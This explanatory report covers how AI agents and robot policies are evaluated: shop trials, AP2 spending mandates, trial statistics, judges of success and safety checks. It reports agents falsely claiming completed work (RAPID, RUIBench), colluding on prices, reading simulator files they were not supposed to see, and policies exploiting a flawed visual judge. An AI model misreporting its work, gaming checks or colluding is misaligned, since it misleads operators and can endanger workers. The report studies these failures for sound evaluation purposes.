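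These trials are good evidence of what can go wrong, but they probably overstate how often customers would exploit an ordinary shop. Many of the customers worked at AI companies and enjoyed trying to fool the agent, and Andon Labs acknowledges that this sacrifices some realism.

### Larger shops and better simulations

Andon Labs applied some of these lessons to a new version of its simulator, Vending-Bench 2. It lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to the research group Epoch AI. The score is now the final cash balance, so an agent can't raise it by hoarding stock. Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average, Futurism reports.

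Real businesses run by agents have done much worse. In April 2026, Andon Labs put an agent running on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that about a month later the agent had sold $5,700 of food and drink and spent more than $16,000, some of it on setup. But it had also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and on some days it ordered bread too late, so the staff had to take sandwiches off the menu. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agent also bought 120 eggs, although the café had no stove.

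In San Francisco, the company gave another agent $100,000 and a shop with a three-year lease. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the agent placed large unnecessary orders and made mistakes in the staff schedule within the first two weeks. In September, Slashdot reported in a headline that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

The difference between the $8,000 and these losses doesn't establish a sim-to-real gap, because the real shops paid rent and wages and used different models. Nobody has published a trial of the same model running the same business in both settings. Still, a high simulated balance is no evidence that an agent will make money in a shop with staff and a lease.

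In a review of similar benchmarks, *AutoVend* (2026) points out that evaluators also learn little from a final balance about how the agent earned it. In August 2026, three models ran competing vending machines in a simulation and could email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they began coordinating prices, and that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. A simulated market is a good place to look for price-fixing, because a real test could break competition law and overcharge customers.

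### Signed spending mandates

An operator can limit the damage without trusting the agent's judgement by having other software enforce the spending limits. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, does this with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. A checkout mandate covers the products, and a payment mandate covers the money. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out how an agent can buy something while the user is away:

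1. The agent drafts the limits. The user reviews and signs them on a screen that no language model controls.
2. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs its contents and price.
3. The agent signs a mandate for that basket and attaches the user's signed limits.
4. The merchant checks the products against the limits. The company that holds the user's card details checks the payment before releasing a payment token.
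5. The merchant's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that basket, and both sides issue signed receipts.

In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user permits an agent to buy a particular pair of shoes from one merchant for up to $200 within the next hour. The agent buys them for $199.

The documentation assumes that developers can't stop planted malicious instructions from taking over an agent, so it treats the agent as a possible attacker and requires ordinary software to make every check. This is the right assumption for payments because the limits hold even if a dishonest seller completely fools the model. But the agent also drafts the limits, so if it lists the wrong shoes and the user signs without noticing, every later check will pass. The signed records can serve as evidence in a dispute, but the specification leaves the rules for resolving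 disputes to others.

Operators should test the spending limits, because the details are easy to get wrong. AP2 defines the maximum for a single payment as a whole number of cents, yet one of its examples uses 100.50. Its definition of the total budget gives no unit. If one program writes a $1,000 budget as 100,000 cents and another reads that number as dollars, the limit becomes $100,000. Testers can find such errors by trying amounts just below and just above each limit in a payment test mode.

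The tester should also send two payments at once. As with the database records, if the software checks the running total and updates it in separate steps, both payments could pass even if together they exceed the spending limit. Under the specification, agents should not submit overlapping mandates, but payment companies are allowed, not required, to reject them.

AP2 has no general daily spending limit. Its recurrence rule can restrict an agent to one payment a day, and combining that with a maximum per payment creates a daily limit. An operator who wants to allow several purchases a day could sign a new budget each morning and set it to expire that night.

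### How much an agent can lose

Suppose an operator allows an agent to spend $100 per purchase and $300 a day. Each payment waits two days before it goes out, and the operator can cancel it for free during that time. On Monday morning the agent starts buying useless things, and it spends as much as it can until the operator notices on Friday evening. The largest possible loss is:

loss = D × max(T − w, 0)

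D is the daily limit, T is the number of days before the operator notices, and w is the waiting time in days.

| Controls | Largest loss by Friday evening |
|---|---|
| $100 per purchase | No fixed limit, because the agent can make any number of purchases |
| The same, plus $300 a day | 5 × $300 = $1,500 |
| The same, plus a two-day wait | 3 × $300 = $900 |
| The same, plus a review every evening | $0, because the operator can cancel everything on Monday evening |

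With a daily limit in place, a limit per purchase doesn't change the total for the week, but it still helps protect against a single large mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point.

The cancellation period has to come before the money leaves the account. The ordinary gap between capture and settlement doesn't count, because a buyer usually can't cancel during it. AP2 lets a mandate set a later payment date, but a date alone doesn't give anyone the right to cancel, so the operator should test cancellation with a small real payment. Waiting can also make an agent miss a purchase that may sell out, such as concert tickets.

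The calculation depends on someone recognising the mistake. An order for rubber gloves looks normal in a café's accounts, and an agent with a $300 daily limit could spend $9,000 on such orders in 30 days without breaking a rule. A limit on total spending would cap this loss. The limits also have to apply to all cards and agents combined, or three agents with $300 each could spend $900 a day.

A spending limit doesn't cover what an agent gives away or promises. One of Andon Labs' agents held a "happy hour" in which it sold $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked for a thousand of these credits, and the agent agreed to sell $50,000 of credit for $1,000. It also offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. A limit on outgoing payments would not have applied, because money was coming in. The agent later estimated that the goods it had promised would cost $493,345, and it cancelled orders after asking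 Andon Labs for guidance.

Contracts can create the same problem. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic's agents were ready to guarantee a customer a January price of 65 cents a pound for 400 pounds of onions, and to pay the customer the difference if the market price was higher. If the market price had reached $1.65 a pound, the shop would have owed $400 without having bought any onions. An employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. An operator can block the happy hour with a minimum selling price and a cap on store credit, but a person needs to read an unusual contract before the agent agrees to it.

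## Drawing conclusions from few physical trials

An operator can check most payment controls with a few small purchases. Trials on physical equipment cost much more, so testers tend to stop after a few dozen. That is enough to expose a bad agent but not to show that a good one is safe.

*AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers ran more than 2,500 trials on four robot set-ups at three institutions to compare the robot-control model OpenVLA with its rivals. Resetting the scenes, running the policies and recording the results took over 100 hours of labour, or about two and a half minutes per trial. Trials also wear out motors and grippers. Testers can usually run only 10 to 60 trials in each setting, according to *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025).

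### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a robot moves a vial 30 times without dropping it. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on p is the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

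| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | 3/n | Labour at 2.4 minutes a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 1.2 hours |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 12 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% | 120 hours |

After 30 trials without a drop, the robot could still be dropping almost one vial in ten. At that rate, it would have a 63% chance of dropping at least one of the next ten. If it had dropped one of the 30, its drop rate could be as high as about 15%. The endoscope controller that finally completed 21 attempts without an emergency stop could still need one in up to 13% of attempts.

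The limit applies only to the conditions that the tester sampled. Thirty trials with the vial in the same place give little evidence about performance when it is elsewhere. The limit also applies only to the version tested, so if a developer changes the policy after a failure, the count has to restart from zero.

### Telling two policies apart

Comparing two good policies takes even more trials. If one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 80%, and each gets 20 trials, the worse one will match or beat the better one about a quarter of the time.

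The number of trials needed for each policy is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. The factor of 7.85 corresponds to a 5% chance of finding a difference between equal policies and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For 90% against 80%, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 200 trials of each policy. Distinguishing 90% from 70% takes about 60 trials of each, and 90% from 85% about 680.

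A study with 20 trials per policy can find a large improvement but will miss most small ones. If it finds no significant difference, the operator can't conclude that the policies are equally good.

### Keeping the comparison fair

More trials don't help if the conditions favour one policy. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After someone rearranged the laboratory, it failed all eight trials from the same starting positions. If the rearrangement had made no difference, the chance of all 13 successes falling in the first 20 trials would have been about 1 in 480. If the team had tested one policy before the rearrangement and another after it, they could have mistaken the effect of the room for a difference between the policies.

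The starting position mattered just as much. Two policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of trials overall, but both always succeeded from three of the five starting positions and mostly failed from another. If a tester had happened to start either policy from the easy positions more often, that policy could have looked much better.

Toyota Research Institute's LBM team (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, used a procedure that guards against both problems. The team wanted to know whether training a policy on many tasks first makes it better at a new one. It ran 1,800 real trials, with 50 for each policy on each task under each set of conditions:

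1. The evaluator arranges the objects to match a picture laid over the live camera view.
2. Every policy runs once from that starting scene, in random order, and the evaluator restores the scene after each run.
3. The evaluator doesn't know which policy is running.
4. The evaluator answers a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about each step, such as whether the robot grasped the apple.
5. The group moves on to a new starting scene.

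Running the policies close together in time means that a change in the light or a worn gripper affects them all about equally. Random order keeps one policy from always going first. Blinding matters when the evaluator decides when to end each run, because someone hoping for a particular result might give a favoured policy a few more seconds.

Success rates showed a clear advantage for the policy with broader training on only two of five difficult new tasks. When the Toyota team counted how many steps each policy completed, the advantage was clear on four. Step counts used more of the information in each trial, since two policies that both fail a task may complete very different numbers of steps. But these results apply to the particular trained versions tested. Training the same policy again could produce a better or worse version, and more trials of the first version would not reveal that.

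### Why repeated checking misleads

An ordinary statistical test has a 5% risk of a false finding only if evaluators check the results once, after a number of trials chosen in advance. Evaluators may want to save on expensive trials by checking after every few and stopping once the difference looks significant, but this raises the risk.

Even when two policies are equally good, one will sometimes be ahead by chance partway through the trials. A tester who checks only at the end has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a significant difference. One who checks ten times, at equal intervals, and stops at the first significant result has about a 19% chance, because stopping can make a temporary lead the final result.

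Adding trials when a test comes out just short of significance also raises the risk of a false finding, even if the tester does it only once. Snyder and colleagues simulated comparisons between equally good policies and applied a standard test, Barnard's test, after each new trial. It falsely found a difference more often than the 5% limit allows, while tests designed for repeated checking stayed within the limit.

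### Stopping as soon as there is enough evidence

One of those tests is STEP, which Snyder and colleagues developed for trials that end in success or failure. The tester sets a maximum number of trials and a total risk of a false finding, usually 5%. STEP divides that risk equally among the possible stopping points. After each pair of trials, the tester can stop only if the policies' results differ enough to keep the accumulated risk within the share allotted so far.

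| Comparison on a real robot | Success rates | Trials of each before STEP decided |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, after less or more training | 56% and 92% | 19 to 23 |
| Cleaning up a spill, with unfamiliar or familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 8 to 13 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, with distracting objects more or less often | 59% and 68% | Undecided after 100 |
| The same carrot task, with two different policies | 68% and 76% | Undecided after 100 |

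More than half of the 50 trials available for each policy in the first two comparisons were unnecessary. The ranges come from setting the maximum at 50, 200 or 500 trials, which made little difference. Stopping early saves trials on easy comparisons, but hard ones still need many. For the two carrot comparisons, the team estimated that a reliable answer would take a budget of about 500 trials of each policy.

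Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduce N-SCORE, which also accepts partial credit. It works like a series of bets that the new policy is better. The evidence X starts at 1, and each pair of trials multiplies it:

new X = old X × [1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)]

The scores r₁ and r₀, for the new and old policies, run from 0 to 1. The stake ξ, also between 0 and 1, can depend on earlier results but not on the upcoming trial. With a stake of 0.5, X grows by half when only the new policy succeeds, shrinks by half when only the old one does, and stays the same when they tie. The tester declares the new policy better if X reaches 20, which takes eight wins without a loss.

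If the new policy is no better, these bets are fair at best. A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and can't borrow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching $20, however long the game lasts. The tester can therefore check X after every trial and still keep the risk of a false finding to at most 5%.

The team applied several sequential tests to the Toyota results for the five difficult tasks, which had originally used 500 real trials. With only success or failure recorded, the tests would have needed roughly 16% to 25% fewer trials. With partial credit, N-SCORE needed 286 trials, or 43% fewer. One task, cutting an apple, was still undecided after 50 pass-or-fail trials of each policy, but was decided after 29 with partial credit.

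But partial credit, like the average scores for beamline code, can hide a serious error such as a dropped flask. Before trials of costly actions begin, the tester should decide either to score damage separately or to penalize it heavily.

Stopping early also leaves a poor estimate of the winner's success rate. A policy that has succeeded in 17 of 19 trials could have a true success rate anywhere from about 67% to 99%. The operator may know that the new policy beats the old one but still need hundreds of trials to show that it rarely fails.

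### Ranking more than two policies

Comparing five policies with each other takes ten pairwise comparisons. If each comparison had a 5% risk of error, the chance of at least one error could be much higher than 5%. The usual solution is to allow each comparison a tenth of the total acceptable risk, but this stricter standard requires more trials for every pair.

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) starts with the same total risk, but when the test settles one pair, that pair's share passes to the undecided pairs, which then need less evidence. If B beats A and C beats B, the method can also skip testing C against A. At each point it prioritises trials that are likely to settle a comparison soon, and the tester can stop at any time with a partial ranking.

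AnyRank can use simulated results to decide how to divide the risk at the start. It gives larger shares to the pairs the simulator predicts will be easiest to separate, so that those comparisons can finish early and their shares can go to the remaining pairs. If the simulator is wrong, the real trials may take longer, but the limit on mistakes still holds as long as the tester fixed the shares beforehand. This approach suits a simulator that ranks policies well but gets their success rates wrong. On existing sets of robot results, AnyRank needed up to 50% fewer real trials than other methods with the same kind of guarantee.

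### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

To estimate a single policy's success rate, a tester can combine simulated and real trials directly. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, call their method SureSim:

1. Draw a large number of scenes at random from the conditions of interest and recreate them all in a simulator.
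2. Run the policy in every simulated scene.
3. Pick a few of the scenes at random and run the policy there on the real robot.
4. For each of these scenes, subtract the simulated score from the real one.
5. Add the average difference to the average of all the simulated scores, then calculate a confidence interval.

If n scenes have both real and simulated scores and another N have only simulated ones, the estimate is:

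estimate = [1/(n + N)] × Σ fᵢ + (1/n) × Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the simulated score and Yᵢ the real one. The first sum covers every scene, and the second covers only the pairs.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 400 of 500 simulated scenes, or 80%. The tester repeats 50 of those scenes on the real robot, and the policy succeeds in 32, compared with 41 of the same 50 in the simulator. The difference is (32 − 41)/50, or −18 percentage points, so SureSim's estimate of the real success rate is 80% minus 18 points, or 62%. The real trials alone would have given 64%. SureSim's estimate is lower because the 50 scenes were slightly easier than average, at least in the simulator, where the policy succeeded in 82% of them.

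The correction removes the simulator's average error, but it is uncertain because it comes from only 50 pairs. Simulation helps only if the differences between paired real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. If the real and simulated scores are equally variable, their correlation across scenes must be above 0.5.

The team tested this by having robots pick up toy food and other objects. For a policy trained to move a tomato, the correlation was about 0.7. With 60 pairs and 700 extra simulated runs, SureSim gave a confidence interval that would have taken over 25% more real trials to match. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was a little over 20%. The team resampled the simulated results up to 50,000 times but saw no further gain after about 5,000, because the uncertainty in the 60 pairs remained.

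To get even these correlations, the team used the same random seed for real and simulated runs and averaged each simulated score over 20 slightly different object positions.

When the team left out the hardest starting position, the second policy's average real score rose to 0.98 out of 1 and the correlation fell to −0.05. The variance of the differences was 0.029, about twice the 0.014 for the real scores alone, so simulation added nothing. This is discouraging for irreversible actions, because an operator would want a policy that almost never fails, and the simulator would then help only if it predicted the few real failures correctly.

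Hickok's simulator ranks policies well, but combining it with SureSim would probably have saved no physical trials. Across individual pairs of episodes, the correlation between simulated and real results was only about 0.46, and the differences between them varied slightly more than the real results did.

The extra simulated scenes also have to come from the same population as the real ones. The team had about 120 real objects and took the rest from an online collection of 3D models. In one experiment, the second policy averaged 0.77 on the extra objects and 0.82 on the simulated copies of the real ones. If the extra objects were harder, the estimate would be too low, and the confidence interval would not include this source of error.

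### Running trials without an operator

Automating the resets can greatly reduce the human work that real trials require. AutoEval is a robot station that runs a policy, uses an image model to judge the result, and uses a second policy to reset the scene. Zhou and colleagues trained the image model on about 1,000 images and the reset policy on about 100 demonstrations. Setting up a new task took less than five hours. The software keeps the arm inside a fixed boundary, restarts failed motors, and alerts a person if several resets fail.

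In 24 hours, one automated test station ran about 850 episodes of opening and closing a drawer and needed human help three times. Zhou and colleagues estimate that this took about three minutes of human time, whereas running the same trials by hand would have taken 16 hours. If a policy completed 850 suitable trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 0.35%. The station's success rates were close to those from trials run by people, although its judge sometimes mistook a failure for a success.

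The team tested one policy in nine consecutive rounds of 50 trials. Its results were steady for the first seven rounds, then worsened after about eight hours, which the team attributed to overheated motors. The station now pauses for 20 minutes every six hours. A tester comparing two policies should still alternate them, or the second could score lower just because the robot was hotter.

Automatic resets work only when the robot can undo what it did. Where a chemical reaction can't be undone, a laboratory could have the robot practise with coloured water, which would test its movements but not its handling of the chemistry.

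### When a trial damages the equipment

AutoEval repeats any trial in which a motor fails and leaves the original out of the success rate. This makes sense for comparing how well policies open drawers, but many of these failures came from the arm hitting something hard, and an operator worried about damage would want to count those trials. AutoEval's reports list motor restarts and human interventions separately, so a policy with a high success rate and many restarts should not pass as safe.

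The tester should decide in advance what damage will end the test, and should count any trial that was cut short. One accident is often enough to rule out a policy. Suppose an operator will accept damage in no more than one trial in 1,000, and the robot breaks something during its first ten trials. A robot that met the requirement would have less than a 1% chance of causing damage that early, so there is little reason to risk more equipment. After five emergency stops in five attempts, the endoscope team could already have concluded that the failure rate was above 55%. Eleven more stops raised that lower limit only to 83%, though they may have helped to explain the fault.

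The risk of damage also limits how often a robot can retry within a trial. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports tests of a general-purpose OpenAI model that controlled simulated and real robots. In simulation, giving the model up to ten times the usual number of steps roughly tripled its success rate on one set of tasks, because it could notice mistakes and try again. On eight real robot configurations, safety rules, mechanical limits and the need to act in time made it much harder for the model to raise its success rate by taking more steps.

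## Judging what physically happened

The methods for drawing conclusions from a few trials depend on a correct record of every success and failure. That is hard to guarantee for a physical task, because a robot told to remove a screw can carry out every command without an error and still leave the screw in its hole.

*RAPID* (Allen, Conway and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a robot that dismantles electric car batteries. The top cover had 68 parts, and five screws were still in place. The agent had to look up which screws remained, remove them and mark each as removed in an inventory. In one version of the test, the agent had to find the removal command among 39 general services, while in the other it had a ready-made tool for the job. Three models attempted each version ten times.

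In the first version, 13 of the 30 attempts failed. In 11 of those, the agent marked all five screws as removed when it had removed one or none. In the other two, it removed all five but recorded none of them. A missing record means someone has to check the screws again, but a false record could lead a worker to pry at a cover that is still bolted to a high-voltage battery. The attempts with false records were also quicker because the agent skipped work, so a tester who compared completion times could have preferred them.

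All 30 attempts with the ready-made tool succeeded. Allen and colleagues credit the tool's design, which allows the inventory to be updated only after the physical action is confirmed. The agent also had far fewer commands to choose from, so the test can't show how much each difference helped.

False reports are common among other agents too. In *RUIBench* (2026), a test of how agents use robots, Claude Code claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of its failed episodes, and Codex did so in 70.9%. The agents often had evidence that they had failed. A fresh judge that saw only the final camera images the agent had received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. A second look at the same images can therefore catch most false claims with little extra work, though it still misses many.

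### Six kinds of judge

| Judge | What it relies on | A mistake it can make |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | What the agent remembers or assumes | Counting a command as a result |
| Device status | Motor positions, gripper width, controller messages | Accepting a grasp when the gripper closed on air |
| Simulator rule | Exact positions in the simulated world | Accepting an object that only passed through the target |
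| Vision-language model | Camera images and the instruction | Accepting a peg that stopped just short of its hole |
| Person | The scene or a recording of it | Missing an impact too brief to see |
| Independent measurement | A property of the result, such as its weight or DNA sequence | Accepting a reading that fits more than one result |

Device status is easy to collect and often useful. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that improve their own robot programs. Where a program recorded the gripper's width, the gripper had closed on air in 78% of failed episodes, but also in 18% of successful ones, perhaps because the robot tried again. Device status provides little information about an object after the robot lets go of it. *RUIBench* combined robot readings with camera measurements, and its checks agreed with people's labels for 97.3% of grasps but only 80.0% of placements.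 Status messages can also arrive before the physical change, as they did with the smart-home lights.

A simulator rule can check exact positions, but a programmer has to decide which positions count as success. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) describes two ways this goes wrong. In a phantom success, the robot gets credit without fulfilling the instruction. This can happen because the benchmark ends the episode as soon as the rule is satisfied, even if the object is only passing through the right place. In a silent failure, the robot fulfils the instruction in a way the rule doesn't recognise, so a low score can result from a faulty rule. Li and colleagues cite an analysis in which about a quarter of failed episodes involved a rule that contradicted the instruction or required something it didn't mention.

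### Judging from pictures

Vision-language models, which take both images and text, can judge thousands of recordings without anyone writing a rule for each task. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, tested 13 of them on 2,197 attempts from 14 public collections. Most of the failures had happened naturally. The measure was balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of successes accepted + share of failures rejected)

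A judge that guesses, or always gives the same answer, scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. The test didn't include the strongest models now available, which may do better.

The models did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved, but much worse when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. None scored above 0.60 on a set of assembly tasks that required precise contact. The five models specially trained to detect robot failures all scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest.

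Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of one model, Gemma-4-31B, and found that it tended to assume success when the evidence was ambiguous. This may not apply to all the models, though Gemini 3 Flash recognised only 12 of 30 scripted failures in the main test. But two of the specialised models called almost everything a failure, so an operator has to measure how often a judge wrongly reports success and how often it wrongly reports failure.

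Attempts to fix the problem helped only a little. A majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best model alone, but the vote scored only 0.55 on assembly. Cropping the image to the part that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's average from 0.773 to 0.797, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong. More reasoning didn't remove the bias, and wrong answers tended to have longer reasoning. Four of the collections also contained force or sound recordings, which the judges didn't use. For assembly, adding a force sensor would probably help more than examining the video again.

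### Correcting the success rate

Suppose a robot attempts a task 1,000 times and really succeeds in 600. A judge accepts 90% of the successes but also 36% of the failures, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 0.77:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Real failure | 144 | 256 | 400 |
| Total | 684 | 316 | 1,000 |

The reported success rate is 68.4% instead of 60%, and about one in five of the accepted attempts was a failure. Another judge with the same balanced accuracy might accept only 64% of the successes and 10% of the failures. The reported rate would then be (384 + 40) / 1,000 = 42.4%. The operator therefore can't tell from balanced accuracy alone whether a reported rate is too high or too low.

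A random audit can correct the rate. The operator picks 100 of the 1,000 attempts at random and has people inspect the results without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the sample is typical, they will find about 14 failures that the judge accepted and 6 successes that it rejected. The correction works like the one for simulated trials, with the judge's verdict in place of the simulated score:

corrected rate = judge's rate + (wrong rejections − wrong acceptances) / number audited

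This gives 68.4% + (6 − 14)/100 = 60.4%. The margin of error is about 9 points either way, only slightly better than the 10 points from the 100 inspections alone. Such a judge saves little human work, although it can still help people find attempts worth inspecting.

The sample has to include attempts that the judge rejected. If people inspected only the 684 accepted attempts, they would find 540 real successes and put the overall success rate at 54%. An operator worried about irreversible damage may still want to inspect more of the accepted attempts, because an unnoticed failure does the most harm there. The calculation then has to weight the accepted and rejected groups by their true sizes.

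The inspectors also need better evidence than the judge had. If both rely on a video that doesn't show whether the peg is in its hole, they may make the same mistake. An inspector has to pull on the peg or measure its height before the next reset moves it.

### A checker that the agent built

In one part of SEAR, agents practised in simulation without an outside judge and had to write their own success checks. In one run, an agent using Claude Opus 5 built a checker for whether the robot had placed an object correctly. Only three of the 16 episodes it used to calibrate the checker were failures, and in those three nothing had moved. Almost any sign of movement would have separated those failures from the successes, so the calibration couldn't show whether the checker would detect an object moved to the wrong place.

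The checker went on to mark 699 episodes as successful and was wrong in 91% of them. The agent also used it to decide when to stop, so 637 failed episodes ended without another attempt to grasp the object. The agent saved the checker's verdict as a fact in its notes, which carried over to every later session. This run's success rate was 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two other runs with the same setup. Runs often differed by chance, so the checker may not explain the whole gap, but ending hundreds of failed episodes early can only have lowered the success rate.

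A better calibration set would have included near misses, such as an object beside the bowl or balanced on its rim. For its reported simulation scores, SEAR used a separate judge that ignored the agent's claims and tested a frozen copy of the program from starting positions the agent had never seen. Some agents still found information they weren't supposed to have, for instance by reading the objects' shapes from the simulator's files.

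Accurate verdicts can also mislead if the agent chooses its own test conditions. On the real robot, the agents had to reset the scene during practice, and practice on most tasks ended after ten successes in a row. Six practice runs reached ten in a row. When an operator then set up ten new scenes for each of the six resulting programs, only one program succeeded in all ten, and two succeeded in only four each. In one task, the robot had to push a T-shaped block into position. Only 10 of Opus 5's 64 practice starts required turning the block more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the operator's 10 scenes.

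### Why selection makes blind spots worse

An operator who uses a judge to choose between agents will tend to favour the one that benefits most from the judge's mistakes. Suppose agent A opens the right drawer 60% of the time and the wrong one 5% of the time, while agent B opens the right one 50% of the time and the wrong one 30%. If the judge can't tell the drawers apart and counts opening either one as a success, it will report success rates of 65% for A and 80% for B, and the operator will choose B even though A is better. The more agents the operator compares, the more likely one of them will score well because of the judge's mistakes.

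Training against the judge has the same effect, because it repeatedly favours behaviour that scores well. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They used scores from Robometer, a model that estimates from camera images whether a robot has succeeded. For comparison, they trained other copies using the simulator's exact record of the middle drawer. Before training, the policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of episodes and opened the wrong one instead in 14.1%.

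| Score used in training | Change in successes | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B, another visual judge | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| The simulator's exact record | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |
| Robometer with corrected images | +14.1 points | +1.9 points |

A developer who watched only the success rate would have thought that training on Robometer's scores was working. The results carried over to a real robot arm, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after training on Robometer's scores, but only to 10.0% after training on the exact record.

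Robometer had also looked accurate in the usual test, which measures how often a judge scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. A perfect judge would do so 100% of the time, and guessing would do so 50% of the time. Robometer managed 85% overall, but only 54% when the failure involved the wrong drawer. The overall figure was high despite this weakness because most other failed attempts made little progress and were easy to recognise.

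The mathematics shows why both outcomes increase. If training raises the average score while penalising large changes to the policy, the ideal result is:

new share of an outcome ∝ old share × e^(score/β)

A smaller β allows a larger change. Suppose 17% of episodes are successes, 14% open the wrong drawer and 69% fail in other ways. If the judge gives the first two outcomes a score of 0.6 and the third 0.1, and β is 0.5, the new shares are about 30%, 25% and 45%. Wrong-drawer failures become more common even though they score no higher than successes, because they replace failures that score lower.

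The developer can therefore check for problems before any training by sorting the initial policy's failures by type and looking for harmful types that score higher than the outcomes they could replace. In a second task, stacking a cube, Luo and colleagues predicted which of three arrangements of the objects would cause trouble. In that arrangement, the robot stacked the wrong cube in 20% of episodes before training and 69% after. The rate didn't rise in either of the other arrangements.

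The correction in the last row of the table redrew the images so that every object the instruction didn't mention was in its original place. The robot therefore got no credit for moving the wrong drawer. This works only for mistakes that involve moving another object, so it wouldn't detect that a robot had opened the right drawer too violently.

An audit also becomes outdated when the policy changes, because the new policy may fail in different ways. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of judges for robot policies, says the same of statistical corrections. The audit should therefore come after the final selection and use a judge that played no part in that selection. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) used such a judge for driving policies that had learned from another model's choices. It accepted none of the 45 candidate updates in the main runs, rejected 38 and left seven undecided.

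### Successes that break safety rules

As in the ManiGuard tests, even a perfect judge of success can pass a dangerous attempt. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, added safety checks to two existing sets of simulated tasks without changing the tasks or the rules for success. The checks included these limits:

- 200 newtons of contact force
- 5 millimetres of movement by an object that isn't part of the task
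- 15 degrees of tilt while carrying an object
- 87 newton-metres of torque at a joint

Software leaves out a check when the task requires the robot to violate it, such as the tilt limit when sliding a bottle into a wine rack.

On RoboCasa-365, a set of kitchen tasks, nine policies each ran 900 episodes and broke at least one rule in 38.0% to 55.8% of their successful ones. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate, 81.9%, but ranked only sixth for safety. On the simpler LIBERO tasks, 15 policies succeeded more than 90% of the time but broke a rule in 18% to 28% of all episodes.

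A judge that looks only at the final scene would miss many of these violations. Excessive forces typically lasted no more than a fifth of a second, so a person watching a video could miss them too. The checks have to run throughout the episode and use sensors that measure force.

Counting violations also treats a light knock and a hard blow alike, so Fan and colleagues measured severity. For contact force F, in newtons, above the limit:

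severity = min(1, (F − 200)/200)

A force of 201 newtons gets a severity score of 0.005, 300 newtons gets 0.5, and 400 or more gets 1. The policy π₀ had the fewest unsafe successes but the worst average severity, partly because the average also includes failed episodes, which a count of unsafe successes leaves out.

The violation rates depend heavily on the limits. In one task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful episode by every policy broke a rule, which suggests a problem with the task or the rule as well as with the policies. Simulated contact forces can also be inaccurate. On a real robot arm, Fan and colleagues checked for only two kinds of violation and found them in 4 of 26 successful episodes. This confirms that violations also occur outside simulation, but it is too little evidence to estimate how common they are.

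### Identifying what a laboratory made

A laboratory robot can mix and heat the right powders without anyone knowing what compound it made. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that their A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Robots carried out the experiments, and machine learning helped interpret the results. The main evidence was X-ray diffraction, in which the atoms in a powder scatter X-rays into a pattern. Similar structures can produce similar patterns, so a good match doesn't always identify the compound.

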